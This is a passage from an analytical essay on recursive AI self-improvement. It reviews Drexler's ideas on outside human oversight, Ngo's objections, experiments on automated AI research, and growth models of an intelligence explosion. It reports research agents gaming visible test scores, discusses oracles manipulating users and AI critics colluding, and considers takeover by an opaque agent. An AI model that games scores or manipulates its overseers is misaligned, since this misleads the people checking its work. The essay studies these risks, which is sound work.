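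The comparison with microphone feedback applies best to a system that learns only from its own output. In the human-mediated loop, each new question gives the oracle fresh experimental results, even if the people supplying them don't understand them. An executor who copies a table of test scores into the next prompt therefore prevents the feedback just as well as an author would.

Salvaggio's main evidence is harder to answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. This resembles one turn of the loop with a person as judge, since people handed over a whole project and assessed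 the result.

The agents did essentially all the engineering without help, and their early hypotheses were similar to the human authors' own. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

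That supports Karnofsky's old distinction between programming and improving the underlying method, and it suggests that in mid-2026 people were still contributing something essential. But the study was small, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and newer models were already available. The AI reviewers also found many of the faults that the human experts found. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could help train better researchers, but with only two papers, both bad, they could not tell whether these reviewers recognized quality or simply rejected everything.

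They also don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research of this kind. Anthropic replies to the sceptics that ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each person who does choose them can direct far more work than before. Anthropic also sees early signs that Claude's judgement is improving. In one test, the company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64 percent of them. Where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

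Anthropic's reply works less well for an oracle. At Anthropic, people choose the direction and AI does much of the execution, using agents that can do the scaling, testing and fixing themselves. An oracle cannot do that work. When a company asks an oracle for a design and then builds it, the oracle chooses the direction and people do the execution. If AI stays poor at choosing directions, the oracle's designs will also be poor, and people will remain the authors because those designs will not be worth following. If AI becomes good at it, the staff will still be able to stop, since nothing runs until they run it, but it will be hard to keep calling the work their own research.

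## The view that fast improvement needs no agent and can be overseen from outside

The engineer K. Eric Drexler agrees with Tallinn that AI could come to design AI very quickly, and with Karnofsky that this need not produce an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that automated research could improve AI at a pace with "no obvious limits" without a self-modifying agent at the centre. He also argued that people could oversee the process without slowing it, by setting its goals and inspecting its products from outside.

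### Research without a self-improving machine

Drexler calls his account Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Developing new services is also a service. A collection of systems that could develop services for any task would together have general intelligence, even if no single system had it.

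Drexler's argument for rapid improvement assumes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task bit by bit. These tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, so advances in AI would speed up that research and bring further advances. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but he thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

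He thought none of this required an agent. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. A specialized system could do each job without being good at the others. The technology as a whole would improve, much as it does in today's research community, without any particular machine improving itself. Such research might produce agents, but it would not need them to do the work.

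Drexler also considered what would happen if somebody did learn to build a machine that could improve itself without limit. The machine would have to be good at developing AI before it became good at things like seizing power. Its developers would have experience with weaker versions, and they could use its abilities for particular tasks in their existing research. Drexler saw no practical reason to seal the whole process inside one opaque machine, because engineers generally prefer parts they can test separately. Karnofsky had expected fear to stop whoever held a system from letting it rewrite itself freely, but Drexler thought ordinary engineering convenience would be enough.

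An oracle that answers design questions would be one of Drexler's services. His loop also includes services that build and test the proposed designs, which an oracle cannot do. If a company connected its oracle to software that trained and tested every design, the result would look a lot like Tallinn's master program, split into many parts. So Drexler does not dispute that people could drop out of the cycle, but he denies that this would put an agent in charge or leave nobody overseeing the work.

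### Three kinds of human involvement

Drexler makes his argument about oversight in chapter 24 of his report. He starts from the common worry that people make research safer but slower, so developers in a race will remove them and lose the safety. He replies that "AI R&D" covers quite different activities, and that people can be involved in them in different ways.

He first separates basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods, components and research tools, which help produce better ones. Developers use these products to build applications, which act in the world, for example by driving a car. Only basic research forms the fast loop, and its products need not affect the world directly. On this account, the question of how much people slow recursive improvement is about basic research, while questions about danger are usually about applications.

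Drexler then distinguishes three things that people might do:

- **Participation** is human action inside the research loop, such as choosing the next experiment. The work may have to wait for it.
- **Guidance** means setting objectives and assessing results. People might try a new component in an application and report how well it works. Their assessments can then help to train the research systems or decide which lines of work get more resources.
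- **Monitoring** means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the capabilities of finished components, so that people can step in if something looks unsafe.

Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so Drexler concludes that neither has to delay it. A developer who wanted the fastest possible basic research could end participation and still keep the human roles that matter for safety. Applications would still need a lot of human involvement, but Drexler regards that as part of making something people want.

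At the company with the oracle, an engineer who pastes in code and starts a training run is participating. A manager who decides how to measure success is guiding the work, and a safety team that tests the finished successor is monitoring it. Software could take over the engineer's job while the manager and the safety team kept doing theirs.

It is harder to see how the safety team could intervene without causing delay. If each round must wait for the team to approve the successor, the team is participating in the loop; otherwise, the research may get far ahead of the team's review. Suppose each round takes a day and a careful examination takes a week. By the time the team finds a fault, the loop has produced seven more systems, all of which may have inherited it. That may be acceptable if none of them can do harm in the meantime, so the case for outside oversight depends heavily on Drexler's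 distinction between basic research and applications.

The line is clear for a training algorithm, which does nothing until someone uses it. It is less clear for a successor in the human-mediated loop, which is a complete system that the company may use both to design the next system and to serve customers. Automated research also involves running code on real computers, so whether it stays harmless depends on how well the holder has isolated them. Drexler left open which kinds of misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should respond, expecting later experience and safety research to settle this. His chapter makes a good case that oversight can be put outside the loop, but gives much less reason to think it would catch the misbehaviour that matters.

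People outside the loop also depend on what AI systems tell them. In chapter 25, Drexler considers how to keep an oracle from manipulating its user. Suppose an oracle can offer a company two designs. The first would be worth 100 to the company, which has a 50 percent chance of accepting it. The second would be worth 70 and has a 90 percent chance of being accepted. An oracle optimized for results would recommend the second, with an expected value of 63 against 50, or look for a way to make the first more persuasive. Drexler would instead optimize the oracle for how well a design would work *if* the company built it. The oracle would then recommend the first design and gain nothing by persuading anyone. However, the company can measure the value only of designs it has built, and would have to estimate the rest. Drexler also warns that competition might still favour systems whose advice is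 appealing rather than good.

### An eight-day run

An experiment at the company Weco AI came close to the arrangement Drexler described. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repeatedly rewrite the code of a second agent, whose job was to improve programs as measured by a score. Every version of the second agent received the same tasks and budget. A rewrite was kept only if it raised the agent's average result on data the agent had never seen.

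The system ran by itself for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The last accepted version also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

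In Drexler's terms, the staff gave their guidance in advance by choosing the tasks, budgets and hidden tests, and then did not participate. The tests had to be hidden because research agents often game the scores they can see. On a separate set of programming tasks, the starting agent gamed the visible score 55 percent of the time. That rate fell to 32 percent over the run, although nobody had selected for a lower rate, and the production agent's rate was 39 percent. Even at the end, the visible scores alone would often have misled a monitor.

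The experiment also departs less from Drexler's account than the term "self-improvement" suggests. Throughout the main run, Weco's production agent did the rewriting and did not itself change, so a stable system was developing a better product. When Srikanth and colleagues gave the rewriting job to one of the improved agents, it too found improvements, but they could not tell whether it was better at the job than the production agent. The run is therefore good evidence that AI research tools can improve for a week with nobody inside the loop, but much weaker evidence that better tools make the next improvement come faster. It also changed only the code around a language model and used agents rather than oracles.

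### Services that could build a dangerous agent

Drexler conceded that his path could still lead to dangerous agents. In chapter 14, he wrote that services able to build almost any AI system could also build a general, autonomous agent that modifies itself, and that such an agent could threaten humanity's existence. In chapter 12, he wrote that AI services would lower the barriers to making one. Because so many people want to build one, he expected somebody to succeed unless others actively prevented it.

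This seems to conflict with the title of the same chapter, "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The two claims are compatible if people build such agents out of curiosity or ambition, which Drexler mentions as motives. But then the weak commercial case gives little protection, since a single determined group might be enough to build one. Drexler hoped that powerful services would come first, so that people could use them to strengthen security and to study how to control an agent before one existed.

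He also thought an agent might arise without anyone asking for it. He saw "no bright line" between agents and other systems, and warned that a group of connected services might start to behave like an agent even though none of them was one. A company could inspect its design, training and testing services separately and find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Ngo's objections

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo 2019). He thought Drexler was probably right that AI services would replace people in most intellectual jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything. He was sceptical about what would come next, arguing that a very powerful service is hard to make safe and that weaker services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified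 agent.

Ngo doubted that complex work divides neatly into services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split this between one service that understood ideas and another that wrote essays. Designing an AI system may well be similar. Ngo did not object to modules themselves, but he thought it would be very uncompetitive to insist that people specify or understand what each one does. Systems that learned their own internal organization were already outperforming systems that people had organized for them. If he was right, Drexler's monitors would have less to inspect, because the most capable systems would have fewer boundaries that people could understand.

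Even if the work can be divided among services, something has to assign it. Ngo imagined an "overseer" service that combined the others to perform new tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Drexler's research loop has a place for something like this, since chapter 24 mentions management components that allocate resources.

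Ngo also predicted that companies would take people out of the process once people no longer improved the results. Drexler acknowledged this danger and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo expected that even if services reached superhuman ability first, unified agents would eventually overtake them, because the agents would be more efficiently organized and would work harder at improving themselves.

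Drexler's report partly answers the point about dividing work. Engineers usually build separate parts and combine them, as in a self-driving car with one component for vision and another for planning, rather than start with a unified mind and divide it. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler adds that coordinating tools is itself a task, so another service could do it. Ngo had expected this answer and thought the real disagreement would then be about whether an overseer made of limited parts could compete with a unified one. Neither man had evidence that settled this.

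Language models have since complicated both positions. A single model can write research code, judge results and operate other software. This is closer to what Ngo expected than to a collection of narrow specialists. Drexler accepts that these models are general, but he points out that developers combine them into larger systems and give them limited tasks, so the services still exist as roles even when copies of one model fill all of them.

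That could weaken the safeguards he now proposes. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes an arrangement in which rival AI systems draw up plans and criticize each other's, people choose among the plans, and specialized systems carry out limited parts of the chosen one. He thinks the critics and planners are unlikely to collude because they compete with each other. But if they are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes even without colluding. Drexler calls for differently trained systems, which would help if developers paid to train them.

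In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he writes that people are making a "probably adequate" effort to prevent a takeover by one opaque agent. This is a judgement about what people will do, and it does not answer Ngo's claim that a unified agent would be the more efficient design.

### People as research partners

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, want people to stay inside the loop. Their position paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster 2025), contrasts two ways to proceed after people have built the first system. In self-improvement, the AI improves itself with no human involved. In co-improvement, researchers and AI keep doing the research together, and each is supposed to make the other better at it. They would jointly choose problems, build benchmarks, propose methods, design and run experiments, and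 work out what went wrong.

Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI is not yet ready to do the research by itself. They point to past breakthroughs that combined new data with new methods, such as the image collection ImageNet with the neural network AlexNet, and the use of human feedback to train language models. Each took researchers a lot of work and many dead ends, so an AI that made researchers more effective should bring the next breakthrough sooner. Weston and Foerster also observe that AI became good at programming after developers worked specifically on that skill, and they propose doing the same for collaboration, with benchmarks and training data for the skills of a research partner.

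Their case for safety is that people who take part in every step have more chances to change direction and will understand more of what they have made. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, for instance by "solving AI" in a way that ignores human needs. Human partners could notice this early, and the AI could help them find flaws in its own design.

The argument about speed will weaken if AI develops as Weston and Foerster expect. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. As people have less to contribute, a developer loses less by leaving them out, and at some point only the argument about safety would remain. The history Weston and Foerster present also shows that human researchers found important ideas, but nobody knows how quickly an autonomous AI would have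 found them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 437*, that co-improvement was a sensible goal that might be hard to achieve (Clark 2025). With automated AI research probably imminent, he wondered whether the two researchers were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". His doubt was about whether automation would arrive first, and he gave no reason to think that collaboration would work badly.

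### A test of human direction

Weston and Foerster's paper reports no experiments, but Weston has since helped run some. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents, with varying amounts of human direction. A good benchmark had to be valid, which AI judges checked, and difficult, so low scores for the models tested on it counted as success.

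With no human direction, Muse Spark produced a benchmark on which it scored 90 out of 100. When a person told it in one sentence to test whether AI can judge if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, it scored 84.4 on the resulting benchmark. When a person instead wrote detailed instructions on the same subject and supplied a selection of sources, its score fell to 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the three benchmarks, scored 98.0, 83.1 and 65.9 on them, in the same order. On a second subject, whether AI can avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered Claude's score much less, from 90.7 with the one-sentence brief to 84.4 with the detailed one.

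Human direction clearly helped, though it is hard to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources. The result without direction comes from a single run in which the model chose its own subject. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

Most of this help would count as guidance in Drexler's sense, because people gave it before the work began. Someone stepped in partway in only one comparison. After five rounds on a benchmark about hidden bugs in training code, the researchers split the run in two and gave one branch expert advice on what to do next. That branch produced the harder benchmark. The experiment therefore supports Weston and Foerster's claim that people still have something to contribute, but it gives only a little evidence that they have to be inside the loop to do so.

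It is also relevant to Drexler's hopes for rival systems. Muse Spark built the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and served as all five quality judges. As a judge, it found serious faults, including test files that gave away the answers and a cited book chapter that was a copy of a university home page. Li and colleagues still used models from other companies to check whether the benchmarks were difficult only for the models that helped make them.

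### How often the goal has to change

Both proposals leave people in charge of the goals. Drexler would let AI do all the basic research if it could, with people judging the results from outside. Weston and Foerster think people who stay outside the research will miss chances to improve and correct it. Those people may also understand the research less each year, which would be a problem for Drexler's proposal too, because its monitors have to recognize dangers.

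The two experiments suggest that the better arrangement depends on the task. Weco's staff could stay away for eight days because they had a score worth raising and a hidden test that was hard to game. Li and colleagues' model had to choose what to measure, and it did much better when people had thought about that first. If one good test works for many generations, people can write it and leave, as Drexler proposes. But if each successor soon masters the test, someone has to produce a harder one to tell good designs from bad in the next round. Guidance then becomes a regular step in the loop, and the research may have to wait for it as it does for participation.

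With an oracle, people have to participate anyway. If they work with it as research partners, their work takes time but may produce better designs and a staff who understand the successor. If they only carry out its instructions, they slow the loop in the way Drexler wanted to avoid, and they may understand the successor no better than an outside observer would.

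## Whether each successor improves enough to keep the loop going

A company may find that each round of the loop achieves less than the last. Suppose its oracle points out that the training text is full of duplicate pages. Removing them produces a better successor, but this works only once, so the successor has to find a less obvious improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon clears the branches it can reach, and then more picking adds little. A better robot can reach higher, but the remaining apples may still be out of its reach.

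### The growth equation

Economists have an equation for this. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy, and several recent papers apply it to AI:

dA/dt = d · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which in these papers usually means the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant d in front of it is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work and spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

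With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows whenever β is above zero. This fits the history of computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Steady progress in all three has required substantially more research labour over time, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

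AI could change this by supplying the researchers, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose AI does all the research, and let C be the compute available to run it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = d · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, A grows by the same percentage every year if the exponent 1+λ−β equals 1. If the exponent is above 1, the percentage rises as A rises, and if it is below 1, the percentage falls. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

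Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. The tenth doubling takes a little over six months, and A grows a thousandfold in seven and a half years. If β is 0.6, the exponent is 0.9 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before. The tenth doubling takes more than 22 months, and A takes almost fourteen years to grow a thousandfold.

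A fading loop can therefore still produce an enormous change, only more slowly. It would also be hard to recognize early, because the second doubling takes about eleven months in the first case and thirteen in the second, and a delayed training run could easily obscure that difference.

Some papers state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the returns to research effort. The threshold is again 1. In the example, r is 1.25 when β is 0.4 and about 0.83 when β is 0.6. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.)

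Taken literally, the equation leads to infinite technology on a particular date if the exponent is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since progress would reach some limit first. The equation also treats progress as continuous, whereas Ord has another model in which it arrives one generation at a time.

### Estimates from past research

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Erdil and colleagues put it at about 0.83 for computer chess, where the program Stockfish has needed less and less computation to reach the same playing strength. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later studied three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use those estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate.

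Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research, that nothing else slows it down, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months. Under these assumptions, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

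The value of λ is suspicious, however. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although λ is supposed to measure how much researchers get in each other's way, and in Ord's account of the equation it can't exceed 1. This may be because the researchers also had far more compute every year, and progress that came from the compute was attributed to them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and say it would make r too high for a company whose compute had stopped growing. They also give reasons why r might be too low. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

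A more basic difficulty is that research effort is hard to measure. For chess, Erdil and colleagues could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one, which makes the returns to effort look worse. They also found that often no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than assuming effort made no difference. With data like these, neither an estimate of 1.2, which suggests acceleration, nor one of 0.83, which suggests none, is strong evidence.

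### Whether thought can replace experiments

The equation leaves out the compute that AI researchers constantly use to test their ideas. If careful thought can make up for fewer tests, a growing AI workforce can keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the extra researchers will mostly produce ideas that nobody has the compute to try.

Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). Suppose a company has one unit of thought and one of compute, both equally important, and gets one unit of research from them. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much thought raises research to only 1.8 units, and no amount of thought can raise it above 2. If σ is 2, ten times as much thought yields 4.3 units and a thousand times as much yields 266. Thought and compute are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

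In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute and researchers can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each recording one company's staff numbers, wages, compute prices and research compute in one year.

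Their first analysis gave a σ of about 2.6, which makes thought and compute strong substitutes. The second assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This analysis gave a σ of about −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more thought achieves nothing without more experiments.

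Under the first analysis, λ only has to exceed β, as before. Under the second, progress on fixed compute accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. But then a fixed group of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their data don't show which analysis is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but a change in it over the decade would distort both results, especially the second. The first result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold.

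Small experiments might get around this bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already extrapolate this way, and Chan and colleagues think researchers could get better at it. But a single improvement in extrapolation would not remove the bottleneck, because the tests would still have to grow along with the models. Each new AI would have to learn more from small tests than its predecessor did. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same factor.

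### More researchers or better ones

The step from efficient software to a larger workforce is also questionable. Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour, not directly one of intelligence. The equation's logic also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

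In Tadepalli's model, acceleration lasts only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to run more tasks, with less compute for each.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, the calculation pools four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. These imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07.

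Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses a substitute from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over shorter tasks first and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. After leaving out the part of the trend that came from more compute, Tadepalli calculates a return on capability of 3.45.

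Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the runs. So the likelier obstacle is that AI researchers will take too much compute to run, and the loop could fade even as AI learns to do more of the work.

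The 80 percent figure is more robust than the 49 percent figure. Both returns depend on how fast research effort has grown, so an error in that number affects them equally and doesn't change which is lower. But the comparison still relies on task length as a proxy for difficulty. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but failed on research judgement. If AI struggles with judgement in particular, a trend based on task length will overstate how quickly people's share of the work is shrinking. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

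### How close current systems are

Researchers can also compare recent AI models by how much more productive each improvement makes the people who use them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper led from METR and first released in July. They looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour or compute.

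The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Better software that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. For the loop to keep accelerating, those 6.5 points must multiply research productivity by more than 2.7, a threshold of about 15 percent per point. This assumes that software progress keeps pace with research effort, as it roughly has in recent years.

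The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, the evidence that AI made engineers faster was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were probably overestimating. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the recent figure could be well above the average for the whole period and much closer to 15 percent.

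The loop might also pass the threshold and then drop below it again. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on a process that AI can speed up and half on one it can't. Even an infinite improvement to the first would only double the overall efficiency. Other improvements have a natural limit. If a kernel, the low-level code that carries out calculations on a chip, already runs at 50 percent of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

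METR saw something like this when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns from human contributors' work declined much more slowly, and each 1 percent of extra speed cost an estimated $2,500.

In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called its figures very loose and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the reasons they considered for expecting an acceleration to fizzle out, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

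### What an oracle can find by reasoning alone

The agents in METR's experiment ran their own tests, whereas an oracle relies on its holder to run every experiment. The compute bottleneck therefore matters more for an oracle than for an agent, and the loop's strength depends heavily on which improvements can be made without experiments.

Karnofsky's objection that an AI could not recognize a good change without trial and error is weak in some cases, most clearly mathematical ones. If an oracle finds a way to get exactly the same answer in fewer steps, such as a faster method of multiplying matrices, a proof is enough to show that it works. The engineers need only a short run to measure how much time it saves on their chips. An oracle could also find errors in the company's code by reading it, or notice something in old experimental results that the staff had missed.

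These gains may be fairly small, though, and a company can correct a given error only once. AlphaEvolve, which did test its ideas by running them, found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1 percent.

Larger gains have usually come from changes whose value depends on scale. One study that Tadepalli draws on broke down a 6,930-fold improvement in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. It attributed a factor of about 2,700 to changes that work better in larger models and a factor of about 2.6 to everything else. An oracle might propose a new architecture of this kind by reasoning, but the holder would probably learn its value only after an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest caution about this history because companies kept buying more compute and so had good reason to look for methods that exploited it, whereas a company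 with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

An oracle can still reduce the number of experiments by predicting their results. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. If an oracle ranks a hundred designs well enough for the company to test only the best five, the company avoids ninety-five experiments. But the oracle's predictions have to remain good for designs unlike any that people have tried, because the loop increasingly depends on such designs.

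Tadepalli's model also gives a rough idea of how far a loop with an oracle could go, because it sets a ceiling on research output based on the share of the work only people can do. An agent might keep reducing that share, but an oracle can never start a training run or install a chip. If a tenth of the work always falls to a fixed staff, unlimited help from the oracle could raise their output about 370-fold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can replace another. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, the ceiling is tenfold. The loop would fade in either case, but a company could have a very powerful successor before then. The company could also raise the ceiling by letting ordinary software run the tests.

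### The measurement that would decide the point

Tadepalli would most like to know how quickly leading companies' models are becoming more efficient, because estimates range from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year. Learning this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs in Tadepalli's model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, to measure directly how well one replaces the other. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

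For an oracle, the decisive measurement is the percentage by which each generation improves on the last with the same staff, chips and time. If the third oracle's designs raise efficiency by 20 percent in six months and the fourth's raise it by 25, the loop is gaining strength. If the fourth's raise it by only 15, ideas are getting harder to find faster than the oracles are getting better at finding them. A company would have to keep its compute constant for several generations to measure this, while the world's stock of AI chips is growing more than threefold a year.

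## How much human time slows the loop

The speed of the loop depends on how much each generation improves and how long it takes. Suppose every successor is 20 percent better than the last. If a generation takes a year, the system improves by 20 percent a year. If it takes four months, the yearly improvement is about 73 percent, and if it takes one month, the system ends the year almost nine times as good. People lengthen each generation because the loop stops whenever someone has to read, decide or approve something.

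### Growth one generation at a time

In the economists' growth equation, AI improves continuously, so each small advance immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a better design helps only once somebody has turned it into a working system. In his August 2026 paper, Ord therefore sets out a second model, in which capability rises in steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the system's capability after n rounds, and f is a rule for how much the next round adds. Each round has its own generation time, T(n), and adding up these times gives the date each successor is ready.

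Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Steps that short are hard to hear, so a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. A generation of AI may take months or years, and steps that long make a difference.

If each round adds the square of the current capability, starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but every number is finite. In the continuous version of the rule, capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. With separate rounds, the company would have to complete infinitely many of them before a fixed date for capability to pass every limit by then.

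That is possible in principle if the rounds keep getting shorter. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit within one year. But rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on would not fit within any period, because their total slowly grows past every number. Ord proves that capability goes to infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

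1. The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. He calls this the Zeno condition, a reference to the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains add up to more than any limit, even if each is smaller than the last.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, capability will not reach infinity by any date, even if each round multiplies it by 2 to the power of its present value. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, capability will reach infinity after about a century, even if the nth round adds only 1/n. The most extreme growth therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on getting more out of each one.

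Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs working to speed up the chips they run on. If they need two years to double the chips' speed, they then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. Their speed would become infinite after four years if factories could produce the new chips quickly enough.

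### What a fixed human step rules out

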